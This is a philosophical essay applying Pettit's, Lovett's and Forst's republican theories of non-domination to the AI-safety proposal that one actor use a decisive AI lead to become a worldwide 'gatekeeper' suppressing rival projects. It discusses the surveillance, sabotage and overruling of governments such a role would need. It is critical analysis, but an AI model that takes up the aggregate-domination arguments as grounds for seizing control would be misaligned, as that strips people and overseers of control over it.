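# Minimizing domination and the republican case for decisive action on AI

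## What republican freedom is and what an AI gatekeeper would do

Republicanism, as political philosophers now use the word, is a theory of freedom. It holds that people are unfree when someone else has power over them that they do not control, even if that person never uses it. Republicans call this condition domination and define political freedom as its absence, or non-domination. The theory takes its name from a tradition of writers that runs from Cicero through Machiavelli and the English republicans of the seventeenth century to the American founders. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit contributed most to its present form.

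A separate literature on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence includes a drastic proposal for one actor with a commanding lead in AI to use that lead to shut down every dangerous rival project and keep preventing new ones. This would itself place one actor above everyone else, but a theory concerned above all with domination might still seem to favour it if the alternative is an AI system that nobody can control, or a dictator equipped with advanced AI.

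### Freedom as non-domination

Pettit's best-known definition, as Gädeke reports it in *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), is that one agent dominates another to the extent that it has (1) a capacity to interfere, (2) on an arbitrary basis, (3) in choices that the other could make.

An agent can dominate someone without acting, because having the capacity to interfere is enough. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) counts as interference not only removing an option but also penalizing it or misleading someone about what it is or whether it is available. For example, a person who must pay a fine to publish no longer has the option of simply publishing.

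Power is "arbitrary" in this sense when the people subject to it cannot reliably check it. Pettit now prefers the word "uncontrolled" because it is clearer. Arbitrary power need not be random, since a slave who has learned to predict his owner's moods is no freer for it. Discretion alone does not make power arbitrary either. *Republicanism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which has wide discretion but need not reduce anyone's freedom so long as it answers to publicly known goals and permitted means.

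Domination is a matter of degree because it is defined relative to certain choices. An employer may have power over a worker's hours but not her religion, and he may find that power easy or hard to use.

Power can count as domination under this definition whether or not it is justified. Pettit holds that a hindrance reduces freedom even when it is morally appropriate or the person hindered welcomes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) instead describes domination as an unjust or illegitimate form of power, though it notes that theorists disagree over whether injustice should be part of the concept. Pettit's usage is more helpful for the problem of AI, because if injustice were part of the concept, one would have to decide whether an actor was right to take control before saying whether it dominated anyone.

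Republicans oppose the view of freedom as non-interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Berlin compared options to doors and said a person is free to the extent that the doors are open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but can shut any of them at will. The person can go through whichever door she likes, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control.

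The oldest illustration is the slave whose kindly master mostly leaves him alone. Republicans say he is better off than a slave who is whipped, but he still has a master, and the law still permits that master to do as he likes tomorrow. They therefore find it absurd to say, as the non-interference view does, that he enjoys a good deal of freedom, or that a slave becomes freer as he gets better at keeping on his master's good side. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". Pettit finds the same kind of power in marriages where law or custom gives the husband powers that his wife lacks, and in jobs from which an employer may dismiss people at will. He adds that the powerful party may even wish he did not have the power, though his reluctance does not change the position of the people subject to it.

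The example of the lightly governed colony extends the point from individuals to peoples. An imperial power rules a colony whose inhabitants have no political rights, but it takes little interest in them and rarely intervenes. The colony then wins independence, and its new government passes more laws than the empire did. Republicans conclude that the inhabitants gained freedom because they now control the power that governs them, although a count of interferences would imply that they lost it. Joseph Priestley, writing in 1769 about the light taxes on the American colonies, argued that a parliament able to compel the colonists to pay one penny could also compel them to pay "the last penny they have". The colony is the closer of the two models for AI, since an actor that controlled AI development worldwide would have power over whole societies and their governments.

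Critics since William Paley in 1785 have objected that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference. They ask what more people could want if they can be confident that nobody will interfere with them. Republicans answer that improving a master's character and reducing his power can both make interference unlikely, but only reducing his power makes anyone freer, because protection has to hold even if the powerful change their minds. Whether this answer succeeds matters a good deal when the main reason to trust an actor is its good intentions.

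### Law, private power and the state

Republicans judge whether a capacity to interfere is domination by who controls it. If every such capacity counted, police forces and tax offices would dominate everyone and the theory would lead to anarchism. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can then refuse her the key, but he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and answers to her. Law can work in roughly the same way. Without it the stronger party in any dispute would prevail, which is why the jurist William Blackstone could write that "where there is no law, there is no freedom". Republicans disagree about what counts as control. Some think effective rules and procedures known to everyone are enough, while others, including Pettit, require that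 the people subject to the power share in controlling it.

They recommend mostly familiar institutions: the rule of law, separated powers, and entrenched rights. They also recommend contestation, which means that officials must give reasons for their decisions and anyone affected can challenge those decisions before an impartial body.

Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, which is domination by private parties such as a slave owner, an employer or a creditor, from *imperium*, which is domination by the state. The two are hard to fight at once, because a state strong enough to protect its citizens from private domination is also strong enough to dominate them itself. Pettit treats this as the old problem of who will guard people against their guardian.

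An actor that took control of AI development would raise a hard version of the guardian problem. If it were a company, its power would begin as *dominium*, or private power, but it would be deciding what everyone else in the world may build, a decision governments ordinarily make. Most of the people affected would be neither its shareholders nor voters in the country that regulates it. If it were a state, its own citizens might have some control over it through elections and courts, but foreigners would have none, like the people of a colony.

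Most republicans also hold that only agents can dominate, so bad weather and disease restrict people without dominating them. Groups can count as agents, but the political theorist Keith Dowding pointed out that if a group could dominate merely because its members might someday join forces, everyone would always be dominated by some possible coalition. Pettit and Christian List reply that a group must be organised to act together before it can dominate. A company or government in sole control of AI development would easily meet that condition, while a scattered field of competing developers would not, however much power each had separately. The danger from rivals therefore lies largely in the possibility that one of them gains sole control.

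### Decisive action and the gatekeeper

Decisive action, known in the AI safety literature as a pivotal act, is a step by one actor that ends the danger from rival AI development. That actor becomes a gatekeeper if it can then decide alone who may develop advanced AI.

The case for decisive action starts from the fact that a careful developer can refuse to release a dangerous system but cannot, by refusing, stop others from releasing one. In a note in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom writes that competition could force a leading AI developer to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Each developer may have reason to go ahead even if it would prefer that they all wait.

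The philosopher Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing grave crimes, there is no dependable way to settle the most serious disputes between states, and actors have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts as devastation the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. His general remedies are much stronger policing within states and much stronger government above them. He notes that, in theory, a single superpower could provide the second if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everybody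 else in an emergency.

Some writers on AI risk go further and hold that, without a competent worldwide body, the job falls to whoever can do it. They also tend to think it would take a very capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known of them, observes that nobody has found an act that needs only an AI weak enough to be safe but would still prevent every other AGI (an AI with general abilities at or above the human level) from destroying the world a year later. Andrew Critch quotes him in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and accepts the observation, but would rather have many parties reach the same result together. He argues that a single laboratory planning to do it alone creates more dangerous dynamics between laboratories and militaries.

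A gatekeeper's work would have three parts, and each calls for a different kind of power.

An AI gatekeeper would have to detect rival projects. Bostrom's model for controlling weapons that reward whoever strikes first is a ban on nuclear arms, with inspections as intrusive as the ban requires. For AI, the gatekeeper would need to know who was training which systems and on whose machines, even in countries unwilling to disclose this. How widely it had to monitor would depend on how hard a dangerous system was to build. It could watch only large organisations if no one else could build one, but if individuals could, it would need something closer to the "High-tech Panopticon" that Bostrom imagines, in which everyone wears a device that uploads sound and video for computers to interpret. He calculates that this would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world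 output.

The gatekeeper would also have to stop the forbidden projects it found, and it could not exempt states, because those projects could operate in any country whose government refused to regulate them. It would therefore need the means to overrule governments by force, by sabotage or by controlling something they depend on.

The gatekeeper would also have to keep stopping new projects for as long as the danger lasted. The techniques would still be known, and a rival shut down this year could start again next year. Unless some lasting technical defence were found, a single intervention would only delay the danger. This requirement, more than the others, means the gatekeeper would hold a position of power rather than act once.

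The position resembles that of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. On Bostrom's account, one could arise if an agency gained a decisive lead in AI and used it to stop others from catching up. A singleton could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers cannot. But if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, because no rival state is left to overtake it, take in its refugees or show that things can be done differently. With good enough surveillance, it might also last forever.

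A gatekeeper's remit is narrower than a singleton's, since it need only control AI. But to keep that control securely, it would need much of what defines a singleton, above all the ability to defeat any challenge. A singleton need not dominate the people under it. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a singleton, but it would not dominate its citizens in the republican sense if they really controlled it, because republicans care about whether people can check the agency at the top.

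Bostrom considers building a surveillance system in advance and keeping it on standby until an emergency, and he concedes that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". Pettit's doorkeeper has this kind of power. As one safeguard, Bostrom suggests designing the system to run only when several independent parties give permission. A republican would approve, but if those parties could really refuse, the actor would no longer decide alone and so would no longer be a gatekeeper. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and offers no overall judgement on whether the world should move towards such powers.

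A well-meaning gatekeeper thus looks very much like the kindly master. It might leave people alone in nearly everything, but they would still be choosing with its permission, an objection the philosopher Robert Sparrow raises even to a friendly AI. The analogy fails in one respect, because ending the kindly master's power frees his slaves, while removing the gatekeeper might leave people under a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims that its makers and the public did not intend and would not accept), the company or state that won the AI race, or an authoritarian government equipped with AI. This raises the question of whether anyone may impose a milder master to keep out a worse one.

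On the goal reading of republicanism, non-domination is something to promote, so the best act or institution is the one that leaves the least domination overall. Frank Lovett has made this idea into a principle of justice. On this reading, a gatekeeper could be acceptable if it prevented more domination than it created.

On the constraint reading, which Rainer Forst's work suggests, each person has a claim not to live under anyone's uncontrolled power, and nobody may trade off that claim against the freedom of others. So a gatekeeper could not justify its power over people merely by showing that it had kept worse masters away.

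## Non-domination as a goal: how domination is counted and summed

Defending a gatekeeper on the grounds that it prevents domination makes sense only if total domination can be higher or lower, and if reducing it is worth imposing some domination. Pettit gave the best-known argument for aiming to reduce the total, and Lovett has done the most to define it.

### Promoting and honouring a value

A person can honour a value or promote it. Honouring a value means keeping to it in one's own conduct, whatever other people do. Promoting it means bringing about as much of it as possible, even if that requires violating it oneself. A person who honours honesty never lies, while a person who promotes honesty would tell one lie to stop ten other people from lying.

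Pettit applies the distinction to non-domination in the third chapter of *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that the state should treat it as a goal to promote rather than a constraint to honour. The two policies differ only where a government can reduce domination by imposing some. For example, a district's thousand residents might live at the mercy of gangs, at an intensity of 0.6 on a scale from 0 (no domination) to 1 (complete domination). The government can break the gangs only by giving a police chief powers that no court can review, which would subject the same residents to domination by him at an intensity of 0.2. A government that honours non-domination must refuse, because it would itself be subjecting people to uncontrolled power. One that promotes non-domination would appoint the chief, because this reduces the total from 600 domination-years per year to 200.

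The argument for a gatekeeper has the same form, with rival AI projects in place of the gangs. The argument for the chief would still hold if the chief's powers fell on people the gangs had never threatened, as long as total domination was lower.

Pettit makes non-domination a goal partly because of the kind of good he thinks it is. *Freedom as non-domination* (McBride 2015) explains that, in his view, people have reason to want it whatever else they want, so a state can pursue it without telling citizens how to live. He also considers it a common good, which members of a political community can have only if they produce it together. A state that merely avoided dominating people itself would leave employers and creditors as powerful as before. These points support an active state, but they do not show that it may dominate some people to free others, since it could fight private domination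 vigorously and still refuse to use certain means.

Pettit relies on reflective equilibrium for that further step, testing a principle against our considered moral judgements and adjusting each until they fit. He concedes that if promoting non-domination required arrangements "intuitively repulsive to our moral sense", we would have to doubt the ideal, or honour it instead of promoting it. He thinks the ideal passes the test. Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism: An Unattractive Version of Liberalism*, objects that this assumes what is in dispute, that the goal never calls for repulsive arrangements. She adds that Pettit names no practice that would be ruled out even if it reduced domination.

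Saenz's sharpest argument applies the republican complaint about the kindly master to Pettit's own view. Pettit says the state will not need to dominate anyone for the greater good, but this is only a claim about what is probable. Saenz argues that if it is not enough for a master to be unlikely to interfere, it is not enough for a state that pursues a goal to be unlikely to dominate.

Pettit has a good answer for constitutions. A state that wants to minimize domination may do best by binding itself with entrenched rights and courts it cannot overrule, because officials free to weigh up each case would dominate everyone. But this answer works because people write constitutions in advance and officials have to live under them. An actor contemplating decisive action is considering an exception that no such institution can stop, so it cannot use this answer.

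Someone can also accept Pettit's whole account of what freedom is and still reject the goal. Saenz points out that the older republicans were not consequentialists (people who judge acts and institutions by their results), and neither is Skinner. McBride, who finds the ideal of non-domination attractive, suggests it might serve a theory of equality better if detached from Pettit's consequentialism.

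### Assured security and the single act

Pettit had argued earlier that promoting freedom would seldom mean victimizing anyone. In *Not Just Deserts*, Braithwaite and Pettit (1990) proposed that the whole criminal justice system, not only sentencing, should aim to maximize "dominion", their word for republican freedom. Pettit later reformulated the idea and in 1997 renamed it non-domination.

Dominion includes the assured knowledge of being secure, and the safeguard depends on this. Suppose a court could calm a frightened city by convicting an innocent man. If the court is willing to convict the innocent whenever that is useful, nobody in the city is secure any longer, and once people learn or suspect this, nobody has the assurance that dominion requires. The court has then damaged the freedom of everyone it meant to protect, a harm left out of a crude calculation that sets one man's loss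 against the safety of thousands. In general, victimizing people tends to defeat the goal it was meant to serve.

The argument depends on who can imagine themselves in the victim's place. Penal theorists who think offenders should get the punishment they deserve objected that the republican goal could still justify far harsher sentences, if these made other people freer. Law-abiding citizens might lose little assurance from such sentences, because they do not expect to receive them.

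The safeguard is also weaker for a single irreversible act than for a court's repeated judgments. A policy of convicting the innocent would keep producing insecurity, and a government that noticed this could abandon it. After a single act that will never be repeated, people might be right to believe that they are now secure, even if they think the act was monstrous. An actor that needs nobody's cooperation afterwards also has no reason to care whether people trust it.

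Such an actor still dominates people if it hides its power, though secrecy complicates the safeguard. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. If they find out years later that somebody had power over their basic choices, they learn that they were less free than they thought. But if people can be unfree without suspecting it, a loss of assurance is usually a symptom of unfreedom and need not be a further loss of freedom. On this later conception, the general alarm that follows an act of victimization counts only to the extent that it reflects people's real exposure. Pettit's 2012 account of justice keeps more of the older idea, since it requires each citizen to have a free status that others publicly acknowledge.

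Decisive action would not normally be a single act, because the gatekeeper would have to keep preventing new projects. Everybody would know that it had once overridden the rest of the world and still could. This lasting insecurity would fall on almost everyone, and it is a real harm of the kind Braithwaite and Pettit had in mind. A supporter of the gatekeeper can nevertheless include this harm in the calculation and hold that the benefits of acting outweigh it. People who expect a misaligned AI or a dictator with advanced AI have no assured security to begin with, so the same argument can count in favour of acting. The safeguard gives a strong reason to distrust victimization as a settled practice, but it cannot rule out an exceptional act when the alternative is bad enough.

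### Lovett's principle and the formula

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Lovett argues that societies are just to the extent that their basic structure is organized to "minimize the expected sum total domination experienced by their (present and future) members" (quoted by the Basic Income Earth Network, BIEN). Each member's domination counts equally. The "basic structure" is the set of main institutions people live under, such as the legal system and the economy.

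To apply the principle one has to know when a person is dominated and how much. Cotton, in *Lovett's Conception of Non-Domination and Its Implications for Distributive Justice*, sets out Lovett's account. Two actors must first stand in a social relationship, meaning that what it is best for each to do depends on what the other does or is likely to do. Domination within the relationship then varies with three things:

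- Dependency is how costly it would be to leave the relationship. An employee with a private fortune can walk out, so her employer does not dominate her, however demanding he is.
- The imbalance of power is how much more one party can do to the other than the other can do in return.
- Arbitrariness is how far the stronger party can use its power without effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows. A slave owner may use his slave for any purpose, while an employer has to work within contracts and regulations and must usually make a profit.

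Dependency on a worldwide gatekeeper would be as high as possible, because people would have nowhere else to go. Its domination could then fall only if the imbalance of power shrank or its power became less arbitrary. When AI developers compete, their customers and even some governments can switch between them. On Lovett's account, workers in a perfectly competitive labour market are not dominated by any one employer, because they can always find an identical job. Similarly, people facing many developers may be exposed to great danger without depending heavily on any of them.

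Lovett's test of arbitrariness is easier for a gatekeeper to pass than Pettit's. If a gatekeeper published strict rules about which AI projects it would stop and reliably kept to them, its power would be less arbitrary on Lovett's account, even if the people subject to it had no part in making the rules. Pettit would ask whether those people controlled the gatekeeper. The difference narrows if "effective" rules must be enforceable by someone else, because a gatekeeper able to defeat any challenge could also suspend its own rules.

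Pettit measures freedom by its intensity, which is how securely a person is protected from other people's power, and its extent, which is the range of choices in which she has that protection. Calculating a single total requires combining the two into one number. In the calculations here, the "intensity" of a person's domination means that combined number, which ranges from 0 to 1.

Some choices should affect the number more than others. Pettit gives special weight to the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving house and managing one's own affairs. A choice counts as a basic liberty only if everyone can exercise it at the same time. The freedom to build an AI system that might kill everyone fails this condition, so a ban on building one takes away nothing that republicans want to protect.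 A gatekeeper enforcing only this ban could still dominate people, because the powers it would need reach far into the basic liberties.

With these pieces in place, the sum for a single course of events is

D = Σᵢ Σₜ dᵢₜ

where dᵢₜ is the intensity at which person i is dominated in year t, and the sums run over every person and every year of that person's life. D is measured in domination-years, so that one person completely dominated for a year and ten people dominated at 0.1 for a year both add one. Because nobody knows which course events will take, the quantity to minimize is the expected total

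E(D) = Σₛ pₛ Dₛ

where s stands for a possible course of events, pₛ for its probability, and Dₛ for the domination it would contain.

Lovett sums expected domination, includes future people and gives each person equal weight. The reconstruction adds the scale from 0 to 1, the division into years and the assumption that twenty years of domination are exactly twice as bad as ten. Applying the formula to the whole world rather than one society, and to a single actor's decision rather than a basic structure, extends it further. Pettit does support counting person by person. He is happy to assume that if the domination of a group matters, it matters because of its effect on the people in it. The domination of a colony is therefore counted as domination of its inhabitants.

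The three variables could be combined in many ways, but multiplication is the simplest that meets Lovett's conditions, because the product is zero whenever dependency or arbitrariness is zero. If a worker's dependency is 0.5, her employer's advantage in power is 0.8 and the employer's arbitrariness is 0.5, her domination is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. An unconditional basic income that halved her dependency would reduce this to 0.1, as would regulation that halved the employer's arbitrariness.

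Cotton makes this point against Lovett without using numbers. Lovett recommends a basic income, and Cotton replies that minimizing domination gives no reason to prefer it to regulation or a more competitive labour market if these would reduce domination equally. Lovett worries that a state regulating so many contracts would itself dominate people. Cotton answers that, by Lovett's own definition, officials who follow known rules for a public purpose do not dominate anyone. The dispute shows that two people can accept the same principle and disagree sharply about how much total domination a policy would leave. There is much more room for such disagreement about AI, because nobody has observed any of the outcomes.

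### Minorities and equality

Adding up domination allows a society to burden a few people heavily to relieve many others slightly. If a hundred people are each dominated at an intensity of 0.1, the total is 10 domination-years every year. Suppose that enslaving five of them as guards, at an intensity of 1, would reduce the intensity for the other ninety-five to 0.04. The total would fall to 5 + 3.8 = 8.8, so minimizing it would favour enslaving the five.

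Lovett's requirement to count each member equally does not prevent this. It rules out ignoring the slaves or giving their domination less weight because of who they are, but the larger number still outweighs the five slaves when each is counted in full.

Very small amounts of domination raise a related difficulty. If eight billion people were each dominated at 0.001, the sum would be eight million domination-years every year, the same as if eight million people were slaves. The two cases would be judged very differently under Pettit's own standard, the eyeball test. People pass it if they are secure enough to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require complete protection, since people may need none against trivial penalties, and social norms may be enough to restrain some other uses of power.

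One answer is that nobody can really be free while others like them are not. Pettit argues that people belong to vulnerability classes. For example, where the law leaves women unprotected, even a woman whom everyone treats well remains exposed. If the society chose its five slaves by lot, the other ninety-five would know they might be next, and their intensity would not fall to 0.04. The answer fails if the five have something in common that the others lack. A gatekeeper that closely watched a few thousand AI researchers, or the citizens of a few distrusted countries, could leave everyone else confident that they would never be treated the same way.

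Pettit's main answer is that each citizen should have an adequate degree of security against other people's power, and should have it equally with others. On this view, the society with five slaves fails regardless of its total. He quotes Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". In *Republicanism* he had already argued that promoting non-domination overall tends to equalize its intensity, though it may leave some people with a wider range of undominated choices than others. One strategy he recommends there is reciprocal power, which means making the resources of the stronger and weaker parties more equal.

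Equality alone is not enough, as Southwood (2015) shows in *Republican Justice*, because a society can make everyone's status equal by protecting everyone completely or by protecting nobody at all. Pettit therefore adds a threshold: everyone must have enough undominated choice to pass the eyeball test. Southwood doubts that people who meet this threshold will always have equal status. Labour law might protect full-time workers better than casual workers while leaving both above the threshold, and the casual workers would still seem to have a somewhat more dominated status.

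A supporter of the sum could give the worst off some protection by weighting severe domination more heavily, for instance by squaring each intensity before adding. The society in which everyone is at 0.1 then scores 1 and the society with five slaves scores about 5.2, so the sum no longer favors enslaving the five. But in a society of a thousand people, moving everyone else from 0.1 to 0.04 by enslaving five would reduce the score from 10 to about 6.6. Extra weight raises the number of beneficiaries needed to justify a sacrifice, but a large enough number would still justify it, and a gatekeeper could claim billions. Only a minimum that no gain to others may override would protect the few in every case, and anyone who accepts such a minimum has accepted part of what Forst and other defenders of the constraint reading want.

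### The extinction problem

Minimizing domination has an absurd implication when the number of people is not fixed. A hundred people dominated at 0.5 for ten years suffer 100 × 0.5 × 10 = 500 domination-years. If they are dead, they suffer none, so the formula ranks their deaths above their continued lives, even if they were dominated at only 0.01. The same reasoning favours preventing births, because every future person is likely to suffer some domination. This resembles a familiar objection to the view that only reducing suffering matters, which is that the view appears to imply that a painless end to all life would be best.

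Counting the killing itself as domination does not solve the problem. Whoever kills the hundred people dominates them completely while doing it, but even if this takes a week, it adds only about two domination-years. On Lovett's definition, which requires a social relationship, it may add nothing. Cotton describes a factory that pollutes a neighbouring farm and would go on doing so whatever the farmer did. Because the owner's best course does not depend on the farmer's behaviour, the two are not in a social relationship, and the owner does not dominate the farmer, however helpless the farmer is. A misaligned AI that was certain to win and had no interest in how people responded would likewise not be in a social relationship with them. A gatekeeper would be, because its job would be to react to what people did. The formula could therefore count a good deal of domination under the gatekeeper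 and none in the destruction of humanity.

One of Lovett's own examples, which Cotton quotes, supports the same conclusion. Several families share a lake, and each finds it easiest to dump its waste there whatever the others do. They ruin the lake, but on Lovett's account they are not in a social relationship, so nobody dominates anybody. An AI race would have the same structure if each developer did best by going ahead whatever the others did. The racing could be disastrous for everyone without being domination, although the winner's rule afterwards would certainly count as domination.

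These results are a problem for the argument for decisive action, which often relies on the danger of extinction. Someone who wanted only to minimize domination could count the danger that an AI would rule people, but not the danger that it would kill them.

The obvious repair is to maximize undominated life instead. Each year of life then counts for 1 minus the intensity of domination in that year:

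U = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − dᵢₜ)

Under the repair, the hundred people have 500 undominated years if they live and none if they die, so their survival counts as better. Because U is the total number of years lived minus D, the repair changes the ranking of choices only when they affect who lives or for how long. In those cases, a year lost to death counts as much as a year of complete domination. Many people would find this implausible, since a slave's life may contain much that is valuable, and nothing in the republican account of freedom supports treating the two as equally bad.

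The new formula also assumes that it is better for more people to exist, provided that each has at least some undominated life. The table compares three cases over ten years.

| Case | Domination-years | Undominated years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people at intensity 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| The same 100 people dead throughout | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 people at intensity 0.9 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Maximizing undominated years ranks the thousand people living close to slavery above the hundred who are much freer. The same problem arises in population ethics, where adding up welfare can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Using an average avoids this problem but gives a worse result. If fifty people have a freedom score of 0.9 and fifty have a score of 0.1, killing the more dominated half raises the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

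A more cautious approach counts only people who are already alive and treats their early deaths as losses. This avoids the pressure to create more people and the advantage in killing the dominated. But it departs from Lovett, who includes future members, and it leaves out people who would live under a permanent dictatorship after everyone now alive had died.

The choice greatly affects the case for a gatekeeper. Suppose that decisive action would certainly prevent extinction but would subject everyone to the gatekeeper at an intensity of 0.3, and that without it people would either die at once or live free of domination. Suppose also that only people now alive count, and that each has forty years left, all of which they would spend under the gatekeeper. The action then increases undominated life if the risk of extinction is above 30 per cent. If instead the gatekeeper rules for a century,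 humanity then lives free for ten thousand years at the same population, and all those years count, a risk above about 0.3 per cent is enough. If the goal is only to minimize domination, no risk of extinction is high enough to justify the action. The conclusion depends more on which lives one counts than on the republican theory of freedom.

A republican could instead keep Lovett's principle as an account of justice and hold that extinction is terrible for other reasons. Southwood notes that Pettit does not claim non-domination is the only ultimate value. Appealing to other values in this way is probably the most sensible position, but it means giving up the claim that concern with domination alone could justify decisive action against an AI that might kill everyone.

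### Justice without legitimacy

The sums considered so far add domination by private parties to domination by the state. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit judges the two by separate standards. As Southwood explains, Pettit takes justice to concern relations among citizens, such as those between husband and wife or employer and employee, and legitimacy to concern the relation between citizens and their state. Justice requires laws and norms that protect citizens from one another, while legitimacy requires that the state imposing those laws not dominate the citizens itself.

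A state can be just or legitimate without being both. Southwood's example of justice without legitimacy is a benign despotism, where a ruler whom nobody controls protects people very well from one another. A legitimate state can also largely fail to achieve justice, because it is incompetent or faces obstacles at home or abroad. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, agrees that an illegitimate state can establish a broadly just order.

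A gatekeeper might be like the benign despot. It could prevent any company or government from using AI to dominate people, and leave citizens as equal among themselves as they were before. The domination it imposed would also count toward the total, but on the goal reading the total could still be lower than without the gatekeeper. On Pettit's account, however, a low total does not make power legitimate.

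Pettit considers three grounds on which a state might claim to be legitimate. It might provide large benefits, have expert and virtuous officials, or avoid imposing an independent will on its citizens. Defenders of a well-meaning gatekeeper would naturally appeal to the first two. Pettit argues that neither is enough for a republican, because a kind and competent master is still a master. He requires that citizens share equally in controlling what the state does in their name, though they need not each consent to it or directly command it. Since legitimacy comes in degrees, a gatekeeper could gain some by letting the people it affects exercise real control over it, though at some point it would no longer be deciding alone.

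Pettit holds that a state does not dominate its citizens merely by continuing to exist, because it has no acceptable alternative. If it gave up its power, other states would take over its people and territory. An AI developer could defend becoming a gatekeeper in the same way, by arguing that someone worse would take control if it did not. Even if the comparison is fair, the argument excuses only the existence of the gatekeeper's power. Pettit still asks whether citizens control how the state uses its power, and one can ask the same about a gatekeeper.

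His theory is about citizens, and he notes that a state in a sense has no monopoly of power over foreign residents, because they are formally free to leave. Nobody could leave the reach of a worldwide gatekeeper. This suggests that everyone on earth would have the same relation to it that citizens have to their state, and that it would need to answer to all of them, not just the citizens of the country where it was based.

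Pettit argues that legitimacy also affects how people may oppose a state. If the state is legitimate, those who object to its laws should contest them within the system, through elections, courts, protest or civil disobedience. If it is illegitimate, they may, other things being equal, try to replace the whole regime. People under an illegitimate gatekeeper would therefore have no duty to respect its position, even if it had prevented more domination than it caused. Pettit adds that the collateral harm from overthrowing an illegitimate regime may still be a reason to work within it. Overthrowing a gatekeeper, for example, could allow the rival projects it had been holding back to return.

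## Non-domination as a constraint on how anyone may be treated

A gatekeeper could lower the world's total domination and still be illegitimate on Pettit's account, because the people under it would not control it. A more basic objection, on the constraint reading, is that gains for other people cannot cancel anyone's claim not to be dominated. Philosophers who defend this idea disagree about what grounds the claim and whether anything can outweigh it.

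### Goals and side constraints

Robert Nozick gave the standard account of rights as constraints in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A person who cares about rights might try to minimize the total number of violations, in which case she may violate one person's rights to prevent worse violations by others. Or she can treat rights as side constraints, which limit what she may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing violations.

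Suppose an actor expects 600 domination-years if it does nothing, 450 if it supports a treaty and 200 if it becomes a gatekeeper. On the goal reading, it should become the gatekeeper. On the constraint reading, it must first rule out any option that puts people under its own uncontrolled power, and may then choose the best of the rest, which is the treaty. An actor can therefore accept the constraint and still care a great deal about how much domination there is.

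The constraint also applies when an actor would be preventing its own later domination of others. A company may not dominate one city this year even if this is the only way to stop itself from dominating five next year. This suggests that the constraint is meant to protect the people at risk, since an actor concerned only with minimizing its own wrongdoing would dominate the one city.

Lovett and Whitfield (2013), in *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, use the term "side constraint" differently. They start from the principle that institutions should minimize domination and ask how far it limits other aims, such as encouraging active citizenship. Some republicans make the principle absolute, as a side constraint or a strict priority rule, while others give it only some priority among several principles. Lovett and Whitfield infer that a state fighting private domination must not expand its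 arbitrary power so far that it adds more domination than it removes. A gatekeeper could pass this test because the test compares totals, so ranking non-domination above other values does not settle whether anyone may dominate some people to free others.

### Forst's right to justification

Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, bases his republicanism on Kant. Its central principle, set out in *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination* (Forst 2013), is that no one should be subject to norms that cannot be properly justified to them as a free and equal "agent of justification". Forst calls the corresponding claim the right to justification.

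The reasons offered must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that people may not make claims that they deny to others, or assume that others share their values and interests. Generality means that everyone affected could share the reasons. In *The Justification of Basic Rights* (Forst 2017), an order must be justifiable to its members both in our best judgement and in actual procedures where they take part as equals, so it is not enough for the powerful to satisfy themselves that their conduct meets these tests.

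A gatekeeper could argue that nobody can reasonably reject a measure that prevents human extinction. If that is right, the measure would be justified in principle, but the people affected would still have had no part in the decision. The gatekeeper would also conflict with reciprocity if it kept developing the kind of AI it forbade everyone else to develop, unless it had a reason for the exception that the others could share. Its confidence in its own good character is not such a reason.

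Forst thinks that theories of justice concentrate too much on who receives what. *Two Pictures of Justice* (Forst 2014) discusses a favourite example of such theories, a mother dividing a cake. Philosophers debate the size of the slices but seldom ask who gets to play the mother, which Forst considers the primary question. He also describes a machine that would distribute goods correctly if programmed with the right measure of justice. He argues that there should be no such machine, because it would turn people into passive recipients of goods, and they would not be receiving justice.

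Forst grants, however, that a dictatorship that secured people's basic capabilities might be "better" by some standards than a destitute democracy, though it would not be more just. The gatekeeper's defenders can therefore agree that its rule would be unjust but reply that preventing extinction matters more than justice. To rule out that reply, Forst must also claim that nothing outranks the right to justification.

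Forst believes that Pettit's theory already contains an idea of respect for autonomous persons, but that this idea conflicts with Pettit's consequentialism. He argues that a categorical right needs a non-consequentialist explanation because it is hard to imagine a value that could trump such a right.

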